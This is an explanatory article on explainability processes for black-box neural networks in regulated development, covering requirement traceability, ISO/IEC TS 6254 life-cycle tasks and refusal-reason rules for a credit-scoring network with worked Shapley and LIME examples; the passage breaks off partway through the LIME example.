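# Explainability Processes for Black-Box Neural Networks in Regulated Software Development

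## Black-box networks, explanations and the people who check them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them, example by example, until the network's outputs are close enough to the right answers. Deep networks, which pass their input through many layers of arithmetic, now read X-rays, score loan applications and detect pedestrians in camera images.

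In all of these fields, the developer has to satisfy a regulator, a certification body, a customer or an independent department of its own firm before the software goes into use. The person who does the checking is the assessor. A deep network is hard to assess because it is a black-box model, which means people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot read the reasons for an output from its structure. A system has explainability if people can still obtain explanations of it. An explanation is information that lets a named audience understand the model, or one of its outputs, for a stated purpose. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, trace research on explainability to the "expert systems" of the 1970s, which were collections of hand-written rules that grew too complex for their users to follow.

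### The trail through conventional software

Regulators approve conventional software based on documents that record how it was developed. Developers derive software requirements from what the whole system must do, break them down until each piece is small enough to program, then write and test the code. They link, or trace, each item to the one it came from. In DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, the last layer of requirements is the "low-level requirements", from which a programmer can write source code without further information.

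A trace can be very plain. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the typical one as a comment above a function that gives the number of a requirement. Suppose requirement 123 for a cabin pressure monitor reads: "The software shall warn the crew when cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet." The code might be:

```
# [REQ_123]
if cabin_altitude_ft > 10000: warn_crew()
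```

An assessor can point at that line and get an answer to any reasonable question about it. The line and its figure of 10,000 both come from requirement 123, which links up to the hazard that prompted it. Two tests, one at 10,000 feet and one at 10,001, show whether the line works. If the programmer had typed an extra zero, the second test would have failed and the fault could have been traced to that line.

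NASA's traceability rule, *SWE-052*, requires project managers to keep two-way links between requirements, hazards, design, code and tests. A requirement that leads to no code suggests that somebody forgot to implement it. If code leads back to no requirement, it is called an "orphan", and the team has to decide whether the product needs it. Aviation is stricter at its highest assurance level, which covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that orphan code at this level counts against the applicant even if it functions correctly.

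Assessors read a sample of a project's records, not all of them. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), written for certification staff at the US aviation regulator, make sampling the primary means of assessment. The reviewer picks some system requirements and traces each one through design, source code and object code to the test results. The reviewer also interviews engineers, watches some of the work and looks for objective evidence that the project followed its approved plans.

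### Where a trained network breaks the trail

Aravantinos and Diehl give an example of a high-level requirement: "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context." Engineers would normally derive low-level requirements from it, but nobody can define an obstacle in terms of pixel values precisely enough for a programmer to work from. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a paper on testing networks against requirements, identifies image input as a barrier to formal specification for this kind of system. Aravantinos and Diehl go further and argue that the gap is inherent in using neural networks. If engineers could split the task into well-defined parts, they could program the parts by hand, and they turn to a network when that has failed. The trail from requirements to code therefore lacks low-level requirements even before training begins.

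A neural network's source code mostly sets out the layers and the arithmetic between them, while its behaviour depends on the weights. An assessor cannot trace a single weight, say 0.0173 in the fourth layer, to a requirement, because the value came out of the whole training run and the weight contributes to a great many outputs. In 2018, Aravantinos and Diehl thought it impossible to interpret the role of a single neuron. Researchers have since worked out what some neurons respond to, but this falls well short of knowing which requirement a neuron satisfies.

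Tests also provide somewhat weaker evidence for a neural network than for ordinary code. With ordinary code, assessors ask for structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. A line that no test reaches indicates a missing test or an orphan. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input to a neural network exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. The three are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have to get such systems approved.

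Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these problems to the logic behind the outputs, which are consistent but come from correlations in data rather than from requirements that a person wrote. This explanation is better than Zietsman's, which attributes much of the difficulty to AI systems being non-deterministic. A chatbot that samples its words is non-deterministic, but a fixed image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture.

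*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent exception, a neural network whose fault could be located and corrected. The researchers had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from plain-language specifications, with no training data, and proved 12 of 15 such networks exact on every input of a stated domain. One of the 12, which computes the day of the week, was at first off by one day for every date because a single constant was 4 instead of 5. Correcting the constant fixed the network. But the tasks, such as card-number checksums and routing tables, had complete specifications, and nobody has a specification of that kind for "obstacle". The researchers also concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule.

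Quite a lot of the trail does survive. The top-level requirements remain. In place of low-level requirements, Aravantinos and Diehl propose to trace the things that together determine the weights:

- the training dataset, in a stated version
- the network's architecture
- the learning configuration, which covers the loss function (the formula that scores how wrong an output is), the learning rate, the random seeds and the versions of software and hardware

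They also want requirements to be linked to data. "Urban" applies to every picture in the set, so it doesn't justify any particular one. The developers should therefore break it into parts such as "one-way street" and "roundabout", and trace each picture to a part. They keep tests too, but nobody expects a network to pass all of them, so the developer has to agree on an acceptable error rate instead. Finally, since engineers develop a network by trial and error, each version should link to the previous one and to the measured improvement over it.

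Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could defeat this last record by handing over only the final version and claiming to have got it right first time. The SAFECOMP safety conference rejected their paper in 2019, and one reviewer objected that tracing data to requirements gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. The objection is sound and applies well beyond this proposal. An assessor with a perfect record of data, settings and seeds could in principle rebuild the network, but the rebuilt network would be as opaque as the original.

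Standards bodies are still working on the replacement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the underlying conflict in aviation, where teams develop networks in repeated, data-driven rounds but the standards call for documents at the end of fixed phases. For cars, Falcini and Lami proposed a "W-model", which adds a second V for data development to the V-shaped sequence of conventional software projects. EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment, lists its machine-learning standard ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

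### Kinds of explanation

Explanations are meant to recover some of what the missing traces used to provide. A common example, which Beaudouin and colleagues repeat, is a network that learned to tell dogs from wolves but mistakes a dog for a wolf just because there is snow in the picture.

A local explanation gives the reason for one output on one input. For example, a network may have called a dog a wolf because of the snow around its feet. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, such as a tendency across thousands of pictures for snowy backgrounds to push the answer towards "wolf". A single local explanation does not establish a global one, because that case could be a fluke.

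Post hoc methods explain a black-box model after it has been trained. For an image that the network labels "wolf", one such method covers one patch at a time, reruns the network, and measures how far the "wolf" score drops. The result is an attribution, a score for how much each region contributed to the output. An inherently interpretable model needs no separate method because a person can follow its calculation. For example, if a loan scorecard adds 20 points for five years in the same job and subtracts 15 for a missed payment, the applicant can redo the sum on paper. But a scorecard with thousands of interacting entries would be no easier to follow than a network.

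Beaudouin and colleagues use "post hoc" as another name for "local", but the two ideas are different. A post hoc method can produce a global explanation, for instance by averaging attributions over many pictures, and the loan applicant's sum is a local explanation that required no post hoc method.

Assessors have the most trouble with the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Suppose a network labels a photo "wolf" and a post hoc method marks the animal's muzzle and ears as the reason. A reviewer will probably accept this, since a person would look there too, but the explanation is wrong if the network relied on the snow. A map that correctly marked the snow would expose the fault but look absurd, so a reviewer who rejects explanations for looking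 absurd will discard the useful ones.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Beaudouin and colleagues describe a partly self-driving car that does not slow down for a cyclist. Different people need quite different explanations of this failure.

| Audience | Purpose of the explanation | What it might contain for the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To find the fault and fix it | The image features that misled the detector, and the gaps in its training data |
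| Assessor | To judge whether the evidence supports approval | How the detector treats cyclists in general, in enough detail to repeat the developer's checks |
| Operator (here, the driver) | To decide now whether to rely on the system | The car has not recognised the cyclist, so take over |
| Affected person (here, the cyclist) | To understand the outcome and contest it | The reason in everyday words, and the name of whoever is answerable |
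| Accident investigator | To reconstruct one event afterwards | A detailed log of what each subsystem computed in the seconds before |

These explanations are poor substitutes for one another. The driver has no use for a log, and an engineer cannot debug a detector from a warning light. The investigator can examine only the data that the car stored, and somebody decided what it would store long before the accident. For affected people, *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, names two purposes for the reasons behind a decision, which are to challenge it and to change their behaviour so as to get a better result next time. The second purpose means little to the cyclist but a great deal to somebody refused a loan by a bank.

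A usable explanation requirement states who needs which explanation, for what purpose, and how good the explanation must be. A requirement such as "the model shall be explainable" is useless because no test could show that a product fails it.

### What an assessor can ask

Arguments about how to check software long predate neural networks, and much of the dispute concerns two sorts of evidence. Process evidence, such as plans, reviews, version histories and signed decisions, shows that somebody carried out an activity. Product evidence, such as test results and measurements, concerns the product itself. *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) contrasts a baby walker with a pacemaker. For the walker, a published standard specifies how to measure the force that tips it over, and the regulator runs its own tests, paying little attention to how the manufacturer organised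 the design work. For the pacemaker's software, regulators relied on generic standards about the development process. In *Scientific Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby, who criticises this practice but does not reject it entirely, sums up the attitude of developers who cannot demonstrate how well they have done as "show how hard we've tried".

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, call the step from a good process to a trustworthy product a "large inductive gap". Most standards call for some evidence about both the process and the product. ISO describes ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, as having some requirements for the product and others for the development process. Product evidence also depends on process evidence more than its advocates sometimes acknowledge. For example, an accuracy figure is useless if nobody recorded which version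 of the model it belongs to.

An assessor who distrusts the paperwork for ordinary code can read the code itself, such as the line that handles cabin altitude. A neural network can't be checked this way, so assessors tend to rely more on process records just where those records are least able to support an assessment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a similar concern that the draft ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed model.

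An invented case illustrates the difference for explanations. The development plan for the dog-and-wolf network requires the team to explain every misclassified picture before release, and the project file contains 300 heat maps, which are pictures with the important regions coloured in.

Process evidence is the right evidence for checking whether the team did the work. Each map has a date, a model version and a reviewer's signature. The assessor samples a dozen maps, talks to the reviewer and compares the dates with the plan, and can then settle the question much as for any other software.

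*Are the explanations faithful?* Suppose a scripting mistake had made the tool load last month's network all along. The plan, the signatures and the 300 maps would still be in the file and would look just as they do now, so nobody can tell from these records whether the maps are right. Somebody has to take the released model, blank out the regions that a map marks as important, and check whether the model's answer changes. If the assessor does this personally, it is re-performance, which means that the assessor repeats work the developer has reported.

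*Did the explanations change anything?* If faithful maps repeatedly show the network relying on snow, the team may still have filed them and released the network anyway. Or the minutes may record a decision to collect pictures of wolves on grass, which is better, but minutes prove only that people made a decision. The team can test whether it worked by giving the old and new versions of the network fresh pictures of dogs in snow and counting how many dogs each labels as wolves. When an explanation is meant for operators, the team can measure whether they catch more of the network's mistakes with it than without it.

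## ISO/IEC TS 6254: explanation tasks at each stage of development

ISO/IEC TS 6254 gives the most general guidance on what work a team needs to schedule to explain a black-box model, and when. The international standards bodies ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in September 2025, and it covers machine learning in any industry (ISO/IEC, 2025).

A technical specification (TS) ranks below a full International Standard. ISO issues one when a subject is still developing technically or when a standard may follow later, according to *Extraction Of Technical Information From Normative Documents Using Automated Methods* (2018). According to its scope, TS 6254 describes methods and gives guidance on where they apply, and its foreword refers to the voluntary nature of standards. Certification bodies need requirements that a product can pass or fail, so an assessor learns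 very little from a supplier's claim to "comply with TS 6254". However, ISO/IEC intends the document to help firms comply with regulations, and INCITS, the US committee for information technology standards, has adopted ISO's text unchanged.

The full text of ISO/IEC TS 6254 costs 204 Swiss francs. The free preview of the published edition stops early in the clause on stakeholders, and after that only headings and page numbers are public. The headings give the order of the stages and name the methods, but readers have to infer the tasks. This section uses an invented project as an example, in which a railway company trains a network to flag cracked train wheels in photographs and a depot inspector examines each flagged wheel by hand. The tasks, outputs and users in this example are interpretations of the headings, not ISO/IEC's wording.

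ISO/IEC's list of stakeholders includes AI users, developers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers and the "AI subject", the person whom a decision affects. It also includes the AI evaluator, the AI auditor and the regulator, who do the work of an assessor. Broadly, an evaluator tests a system and an auditor checks the organisation behind it. The headings for these three roles start on page 8, along with six others, so each role can get only a few lines, too few for the checklist an assessor might want.

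### Rationales and justifications

ISO/IEC defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A reason can be a rationale, which is information on which the system based its decision, or a justification, which is information that would be enough to reach the same decision, whether or not the system used it. Either counts as an explanation once somebody puts it in a form people can understand.

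Suppose depot staff draw chalk circles around suspected cracks, and the network has learned to look for chalk. The chalk is then the rationale for a flag. "There is a 12 mm crack near the rim" is a justification, which may be true and sufficient even though it is unrelated to what the network did. TS 6254 also accepts that an explanation for end users can put comprehension ahead of faithfulness, which is reasonable for users who only want to know what to do next. Because the document allows both rationales and justifications, an assessor who receives explanations prepared under it should ask which kind each one is.

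### The eight stages

For three of the eight stages, ISO/IEC describes two kinds of work. Developers have to build, evaluate and deploy the "explainability component", the software that produces explanations, like any other part of the product. Explanations also help them build, evaluate and deploy the model itself. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) makes a related distinction in its definitions between the system that explains and the system that people want to understand, which may be different systems.

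At inception, the team works out who needs explanations and for what. The inspector needs to know where on the wheel to look, while the rail safety authority needs to know under what conditions the network misses cracks. The team turns these needs into explanation requirements, which developers build to and assessors later test against. Leaving the requirements until after training is expensive because some kinds of explanation depend on the network's design.

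During design and development, the team chooses an explanation method and builds the component that applies it, here a program that outlines part of the photograph. Interface engineers need the program, and an assessor needs a record of why the team preferred this method to others. The developers also use the outlines to check the model. If early outlines circle chalk rather than metal, they have found a fault that would not show in the accuracy figures, because most chalked wheels in the test set are cracked. They then produce a defect report and a batch of new photographs without chalk.

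The subclause on verification and validation is the longest of those on the life cycle, at about two pages, and covers the evaluation of the explainability component. This stage produces a test report on the explanations, for use by evaluators and other assessors. Two properties defined by ISO/IEC are obvious candidates to measure. Behavioural accuracy is how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Simulatability is whether people can apply the explanation in their heads and arrive at the system's output.

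Behavioural accuracy is easy to compute. Suppose the explanation is "the network flags any crack longer than 10 mm". If this rule matches the network's output on 188 of 200 photographs, its behavioural accuracy is 94%. But the rule could score just as well if the network were detecting chalk marks that staff had drawn on the long cracks. Photographs of long cracks without chalk would show which feature the network uses, but an ordinary test set may contain hardly any.

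At the same stage, the team also uses explanations as evidence about the model. A tester might take 1,000 correct flags, count how many outlines lie on metal, and record the count in the safety file for the assessor. The count is useless if the outlines are unfaithful, so the team has to test the component that draws them first. Teams under deadline pressure can easily get this order wrong, because pictures of a model working well are more welcome than a test of the software that drew them.

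At deployment, the team installs the component next to the model, confirms that both are the versions it tested, and tells inspectors what an outline means. The operator keeps the release record. Explanations can also inform the decision to launch. If the outlines at a new depot keep landing on a lamp reflection that the old depot didn't have, the company can hold the system back there.

In operation, the inspector uses each outline within about a minute, and the system stores it as an explanation record with the photograph, model version, method, settings and date. Monitoring staff can check these records for changes, such as a growing share of outlines that fall outside the wheel.

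Continuous validation matters most for a model that keeps learning in service. An update can change what the network relies on while barely changing its accuracy, so the team reruns the faithfulness tests on every new version and gives the dated results to the operator and the regulator. At re-evaluation, the team checks whether the original requirements still fit, for instance after the company extends the system from passenger trains to freight. The team then gives the developers and the assessor either revised requirements or a signed decision to keep the existing ones.

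When the network is retired, the company has to archive the photographs, the old model and the component that draws the outlines, in working order. Investigators of a derailment may want to know why the network passed a particular wheel two years earlier, and they would need all three to find out. The stored outlines won't help, because the component drew them only for flagged wheels.

In the contents list of ISO/IEC TS 6254, every heading from deployment to re-evaluation starts on page 14, while the catalogue of methods takes up about 25 pages. Research also focuses more on methods. *XAIR* (2023), a review of 227 survey articles on explainable AI, classed about 44% of them as work on explanation methods and about 6% as work on requirements.

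### Four families of method

ISO/IEC sorts the methods into four technical approaches. Empirical analysis means experiments on the model's outputs. The railway team might count missed cracks separately for dry and wet wheels and find that the network misses 2% on dry wheels and 11% on wet ones. The safety authority then knows to trust the network less on wet wheels, even though nobody has examined its internal workings.

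For post hoc interpretation, the team could train a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the network's flags. The tree would provide a global explanation simple enough for people to read, but because of that simplicity it will only approximate the network.

An inherently interpretable component is a part of the system that people can understand directly. For example, a neural network could measure the length and depth of each crack, and a short rule could then use those measurements to decide whether to flag the wheel. An inspector could check the rule's decision by measuring the cracks, but the network would remain a black box.

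Architecture- and task-driven explainability means designing the network, or the task it learns, so that it produces explanations. One method listed under this heading is "rationale-based processing", in which a wheel network might select a small part of the photograph and judge that part alone. Chalk could still influence which part it selects, but the final judgement can't depend on anything outside the selection. The list also includes "rationale generation as auxiliary output", where the network produces a reason alongside its answer. A team should test these reasons especially thoroughly, because a network can learn to produce good reasons and good answers without any connection between them.

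A team describes the need for an explanation before choosing a method to meet it. The properties in TS 6254 include the audience's expertise, the activity for which people want the explanation, and its scope, completeness and depth. The explanation can take the form of numbers, pictures, text, structured data, examples or an interactive tool. The inspector has no training in machine learning and deals with one wheel at a time, so a local explanation in the form of a picture seems suitable. The safety authority has specialists and several months, and must consider a whole fleet, so a table of miss rates suits it better.

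Technical constraints may then rule out a method that fits the need. They cover how widely the method applies, how much access to the model it requires, and what sort of display it needs. On access, ISO/IEC separates two meanings of "black box": an opaque box, whose structure people cannot follow, and a closed box, which gives outside software only its outputs. The wheel network is opaque even to the company that trained it. If the company had rented it as an online service, it would also be closed, and the company could not use any method that reads the weights.

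### How explanations mislead people

Annex C of the specification covers concerns and limitations. The published contents list gives only the annex's title, but ISO/IEC's public draft of March 2025 includes its sub-headings. In both versions, the annex starts on page 61 and the bibliography on page 65.

The draft lists four problems under cognitive biases: confirmation bias, over-interpretation, "abhor a vacuum" and misinterpretation. In the depot, an inspector who already suspects a wheel would show confirmation bias by taking almost any outline as support. Over-interpretation would be treating the exact shape of the outline as the shape of the crack. "Abhor a vacuum" presumably refers to people's habit of supplying a reason where they have none, such as deciding that a wheel without an outline must be sound.

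Excessive persuasion has its own heading, with a sub-heading on how it interacts with the audience's expertise. A neat outline can persuade a new inspector to scrap a good wheel that an experienced colleague would pass. The remaining headings cover security and privacy, and communication (including information overload).

Even a faithful explanation can cause nearly all of these problems, because they arise in the person who receives it. A team that has run only automated tests on its component has therefore not tested for them. It needs a trial with real inspectors that includes wheels the network gets wrong, because those are the cases where over-persuasion does harm.

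### Writing a requirement that can fail

Practitioners find it hard to write explainability requirements. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight people at the lorry maker Daimler Truck to write them for a legally required driver-assistance feature. The participants did not agree on what an explanation was. Their brainstorming drifted towards performance and safety, which they knew how to measure. When they wrote requirements in structured sentences, they were unsure how anybody would verify them, and the later validation sessions often turned into discussions of wording. The vagueness lasted from brainstorming through validation, though the results are preliminary and come from one company.

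The definition that Leue and colleagues propose can serve as a form to fill in. It has slots for the person who receives the explanation, the thing to explain, the context and the goal. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, add a guideline with ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement. To be complete, a requirement must state an actor, a trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. To be verifiable, it needs measurable criteria. For the wheels, an invented requirement might read:

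> EXP-4. When the model flags a wheel as cracked, the inspection screen shall outline, within two seconds, the part of the photograph on which the flag depends, so that the depot inspector knows where to examine the wheel. The test uses 500 flagged photographs that the team has not used for training or tuning. When the outlined part is filled with a picture of sound, unmarked metal and the released model is rerun, the flag must disappear in at least 450 cases. When an equal area elsewhere on the same wheel is filled instead, the flag must disappear in no more than 25 cases. No outline may cover more than 5% of the wheel.

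The limit of 25 catches a network that drops its flag after any edit to the photograph. Without the 5% limit, the component could pass by outlining the whole wheel. The thresholds are judgements, and the team should agree on them with the assessor before anyone sees a result.

The test does not check whether the outlined part contains a crack, since that would reward plausibility rather than faithfulness, and a false alarm has no crack to outline. A separate requirement must cover whether the outlines improve inspectors' work, since the guideline allows only one aspect per requirement.

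A well-written requirement can still specify the wrong explanation, as EXP-4 does if inspectors need to know how deep a crack goes. The 20 practitioners whom Obaidi and colleagues surveyed rated correctness among the most important properties, but the researchers left it out of the guideline because nobody can judge it from the text alone. There is also little evidence so far that the guideline improves requirements. In a trial with six practitioners, a tool based on a language model cut writing time by 23.5%, and 18 developers saw no significant difference in quality. But the participants also used the guideline when they wrote by hand, so the trial did not test the guideline itself.

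### Two other development processes

*How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (Chazette, Klünder and colleagues, 2022) identifies six activities from a review of 79 papers. The team first decides whether explanations add enough value to justify their cost (vision definition) and who needs them (stakeholder analysis). It then checks whether the algorithm is interpretable or needs a post hoc method (back-end analysis), and how explanations will affect other qualities such as usability (trade-off analysis). It also chooses the wording, timing and form of the explanations (explainability design) and tests them with users (evaluation).

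The researchers then interviewed 19 practitioners from seven companies, who each drew up a process for an imaginary maker of self-driving cars. Sixteen suggested rough prototypes such as paper mock-ups, and 13 suggested usability tests. Their proposals largely matched the literature, but the interviewers had given them a list of practices that included those from the review, which weakens the confirmation. All 19 also worked in agile teams, which develop in short repeated cycles, and few regulated projects have that much freedom to revise.

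The evaluation activity can pass explanations that are wrong about how a neural network works. Chazette and colleagues recommend comparing the users' mental model of the system with that of the experts who designed it. If the designers believe that the wheel network responds to cracks, and the inspectors come to believe it too, the explanations pass, even though the network responds to chalk.

Explainability-by-Design, which Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, describe, is closer to a set of engineering instructions. In phase A, domain experts such as lawyers list the explanations that the system must give, each with its minimum content and a sample sentence. Phase B is the engineer's work and has four tasks:

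1. Decide what the application must log, so that every decision leaves a trail of the data, people and steps behind it. This trail is the decision's provenance.
2. Write queries that pull out of the trail the facts that each explanation needs.
3. Turn the sample sentence into a template with gaps for those facts.
4. Set up a separate service that fills in the templates on request.

In phase C, stakeholders judge the resulting explanations. The researchers tried phase B on simulated decisions about credit cards and school places. The school system needed 12 sentences, which took 3.2 person-days, or about two hours each. That is little effort, but the engineers were among the paper's authors, and the figure excludes the work of connecting the service to a real application.

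| Stage in TS 6254 | Chazette and colleagues | Explainability-by-Design |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Vision definition, stakeholder, back-end and trade-off analysis | Phase A: list of required explanations |
| Design and development | Explainability design | Phase B: logging patterns, queries, templates |
| Verification and validation | Evaluation with users | Test explanations, then phase C |
| Deployment | No activity | Phase B: explanation service |
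| Operation and monitoring | No activity | Service logs decisions and explains them on request |
| Continuous validation | No activity | No task |
| Re-evaluation | No activity | No task, but engineers can change the templates separately from the application |
| Retirement | No activity | No task |

An assessor will like the templates because the same log and template should always produce the same sentence. Huynh and colleagues avoided generative AI for a similar reason, since legally required explanations must be precise and not misleading. However, their method covers only what happened around the model. For a flagged wheel, it could report which camera took the photograph, which version of the network judged it and who signed the result. The reason for the flag would have to come from a post hoc method and be added to the log as another entry. The template would then produce an equally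 clear sentence whether or not the attribution was faithful.

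## A credit-scoring network: reasons for refusal and model validation

A bank that scores loan applications with a neural network has to explain the network to two audiences. Refused applicants have a right to the specific reasons for their refusal. The bank's model validators, who check models built by other staff, have to decide whether the network is fit to use. In the invented example below, a US bank's network uses 20 facts about an applicant to estimate the risk of default on a personal loan. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.25.

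### What a refused applicant must receive

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the US law against discrimination in lending. According to the text on GovInfo, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Anyone the lender refuses is entitled to a statement of the reasons, which must be specific.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues Regulation B to implement the Act. Under its notification rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. It must give specific, principal reasons, so it can't just write that the applicant's score was too low or that the application fell short of its internal standards.

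The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, matters more for a neural network. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car in the CFPB's example, even if it would puzzle the applicant. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. If the network passes an application and a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

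These comments in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. ISO/IEC TS 6254 would allow a justification that the network never used, but a US lender has to give the network's actual rationale, even if it looks odd.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that use "complex algorithms" that they still had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, according to the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*. A 2023 circular dealt with the sample refusal forms, whose checklists of common reasons may not include the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars (2022-03 and 2023-03) on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Its notice describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The National Consumer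 Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

The withdrawals changed the lender's duties very little, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and the regulation, which themselves require specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. Applicants in the EU have separate rights under EU law.

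### Shapley values

Suppose an applicant has $20,000 of debt and three late payments, and is typical in the other 18 respects. A typical applicant has $5,000 of debt and no late payments. The network's estimates for some combinations are:

| | No late payments | Three late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt of $5,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Debt of $16,000 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Debt of $20,000 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

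The applicant's risk is 0.60, which is 0.50 above the typical applicant's. The bank wants to know how much of that rise comes from debt and how much from late payments. Giving a typical applicant only this applicant's debt adds 0.20, and giving them only the late payments adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 arises because, in this network, the two problems together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

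The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved an equivalent problem in 1953 when he showed how to share the winnings of a team whose members work better together. Applied to the network, his method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes.

- If debt comes first, it raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.30, and late payments then raise it to 0.60. Debt contributes 0.20 and late payments 0.30.
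- If late payments come first, they raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.20, and debt then raises it to 0.60. Late payments contribute 0.10 and debt 0.40.

Debt averages 0.30 and late payments average 0.20, which together make up the rise of 0.50. The general formula for the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

```
φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not include *i*. The term v(S) is the network's estimate given only the features in *S*, so the second bracket is the change from adding *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two features, this share is always ½, so debt's contribution is ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30.

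Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total, features with identical effects get identical shares, and a feature that never changes the estimate gets zero. If two models are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two models. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee applied the rule to machine learning under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

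The formula needs an estimate from the network for every possible subset of features, and twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets. Tools such as KernelSHAP therefore run only a sample of them, so the bank's figures are approximate and will vary slightly between runs unless the bank fixes the random seed.

### How the baseline changes the answer

A network can't run with a blank input, so to estimate risk with debt "unknown", the tool has to substitute a figure from a baseline. The calculation above used the typical applicant as its baseline. The bank could equally well compare the applicant with people it only just approved, who in this example have $16,000 of debt and no late payments, and therefore a risk of 0.25.

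With that baseline, debt adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, an average of 0.075. Late payments add 0.25 or 0.30, an average of 0.275. The total is now 0.35, the difference between 0.25 and 0.60. Late payments are now the main reason, although neither the applicant nor the network has changed. Both answers are correct. Debt is the main difference between this applicant and applicants in general, but people the bank barely approved have nearly as much debt.

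The CFPB comments allow a lender to choose reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, where the average is taken over either all applicants or those at or slightly above the pass mark. The comments were plainly written with scorecards in mind, where each factor has its own points. For a scorecard that simply adds points up, comparing the applicant with the average gives the same numbers as Shapley values if both methods use the same reference group. A network has no separate score for each factor, so the lender must rely on a further clause that permits any method with "substantially similar" results, but the comment gives no test for similarity.

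When a model uses 20 features and the notice has room for four reasons, the reference group chosen as the baseline can determine which reasons the applicant sees. If only two features were unusual, both would appear on the notice whichever baseline the bank used. The bank should therefore settle on a reference group before it sends any notices and name it in every explanation record.

Correlated features cause a different kind of trouble. Suppose the network also receives the number of credit cards a person holds but makes no use of it, and that people with more cards nearly always have more debt. There are two ways to fill in an unknown debt figure:

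- The tool can draw it from the whole reference group, regardless of the applicant's cards. The card count then receives zero, which is right, but the tool also feeds the network unlikely people, such as someone with nine cards and no debt. The network may behave strangely on cases unlike any in its training data.
- The tool can draw it from people with a similar number of cards. The combinations are realistic, but knowing the card count now reveals the debt. If cards and debt each raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.60 on their own, and the second to arrive adds nothing, each receives 0.25.

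With the second approach, the bank would give "number of credit cards" as a reason even though the network had ignored it. That reason might be useful to someone studying who defaults, but it would be false in a refusal notice, so the first approach suits Regulation B better.

Overlapping features can also obscure a reason by splitting its contribution between them. If the network relied equally on total debt and card debt, each might receive about 0.15 of the 0.30 attributed to debt in the first calculation. Late payments, at 0.20, would then top the list. Adding up the values of related features before ranking them avoids this, but somebody has to decide which features are related.

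### LIME

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the network in the neighbourhood of one case with a model simple enough to read. It needs only the network's outputs. For the refused applicant, it works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, with some of the values changed at random.
2. Run the network on every copy.
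3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as it gets further from the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually linear with few features, to the network's outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises:

```
L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)
```

*L* is the squared difference between the outputs of the network *f* and those of *g*, weighted by *π*. *Ω* penalizes the complexity of *g*, such as the number of features it uses.

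The four corner figures in the table make a very small example. Give the real application a weight of 1, the two copies with one value changed to typical a weight of ¼ each, and the copy with both changed 1/16. The best-fitting linear model is roughly:

```
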